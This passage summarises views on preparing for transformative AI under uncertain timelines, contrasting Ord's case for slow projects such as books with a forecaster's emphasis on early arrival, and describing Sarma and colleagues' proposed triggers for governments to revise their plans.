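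Ord applied the same reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He thinks people preparing for advanced AI probably undervalue slow projects. The forecaster who publishes their views before deferring disagreed, and thought most people should concentrate on early arrival. They argued that early arrival is more dangerous, that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, and that work aimed at the near future usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at the distant future is less often useful if AI comes early. Both accept a wide range of dates, so they disagree mainly about the value of the work.

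Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what would make a government reconsider its plan. Their triggers include AI that can complete without help software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. Some policies, such as help for workers, can wait until AI has begun to affect jobs, while others, such as investment in innovation, should continue whatever the timeline.
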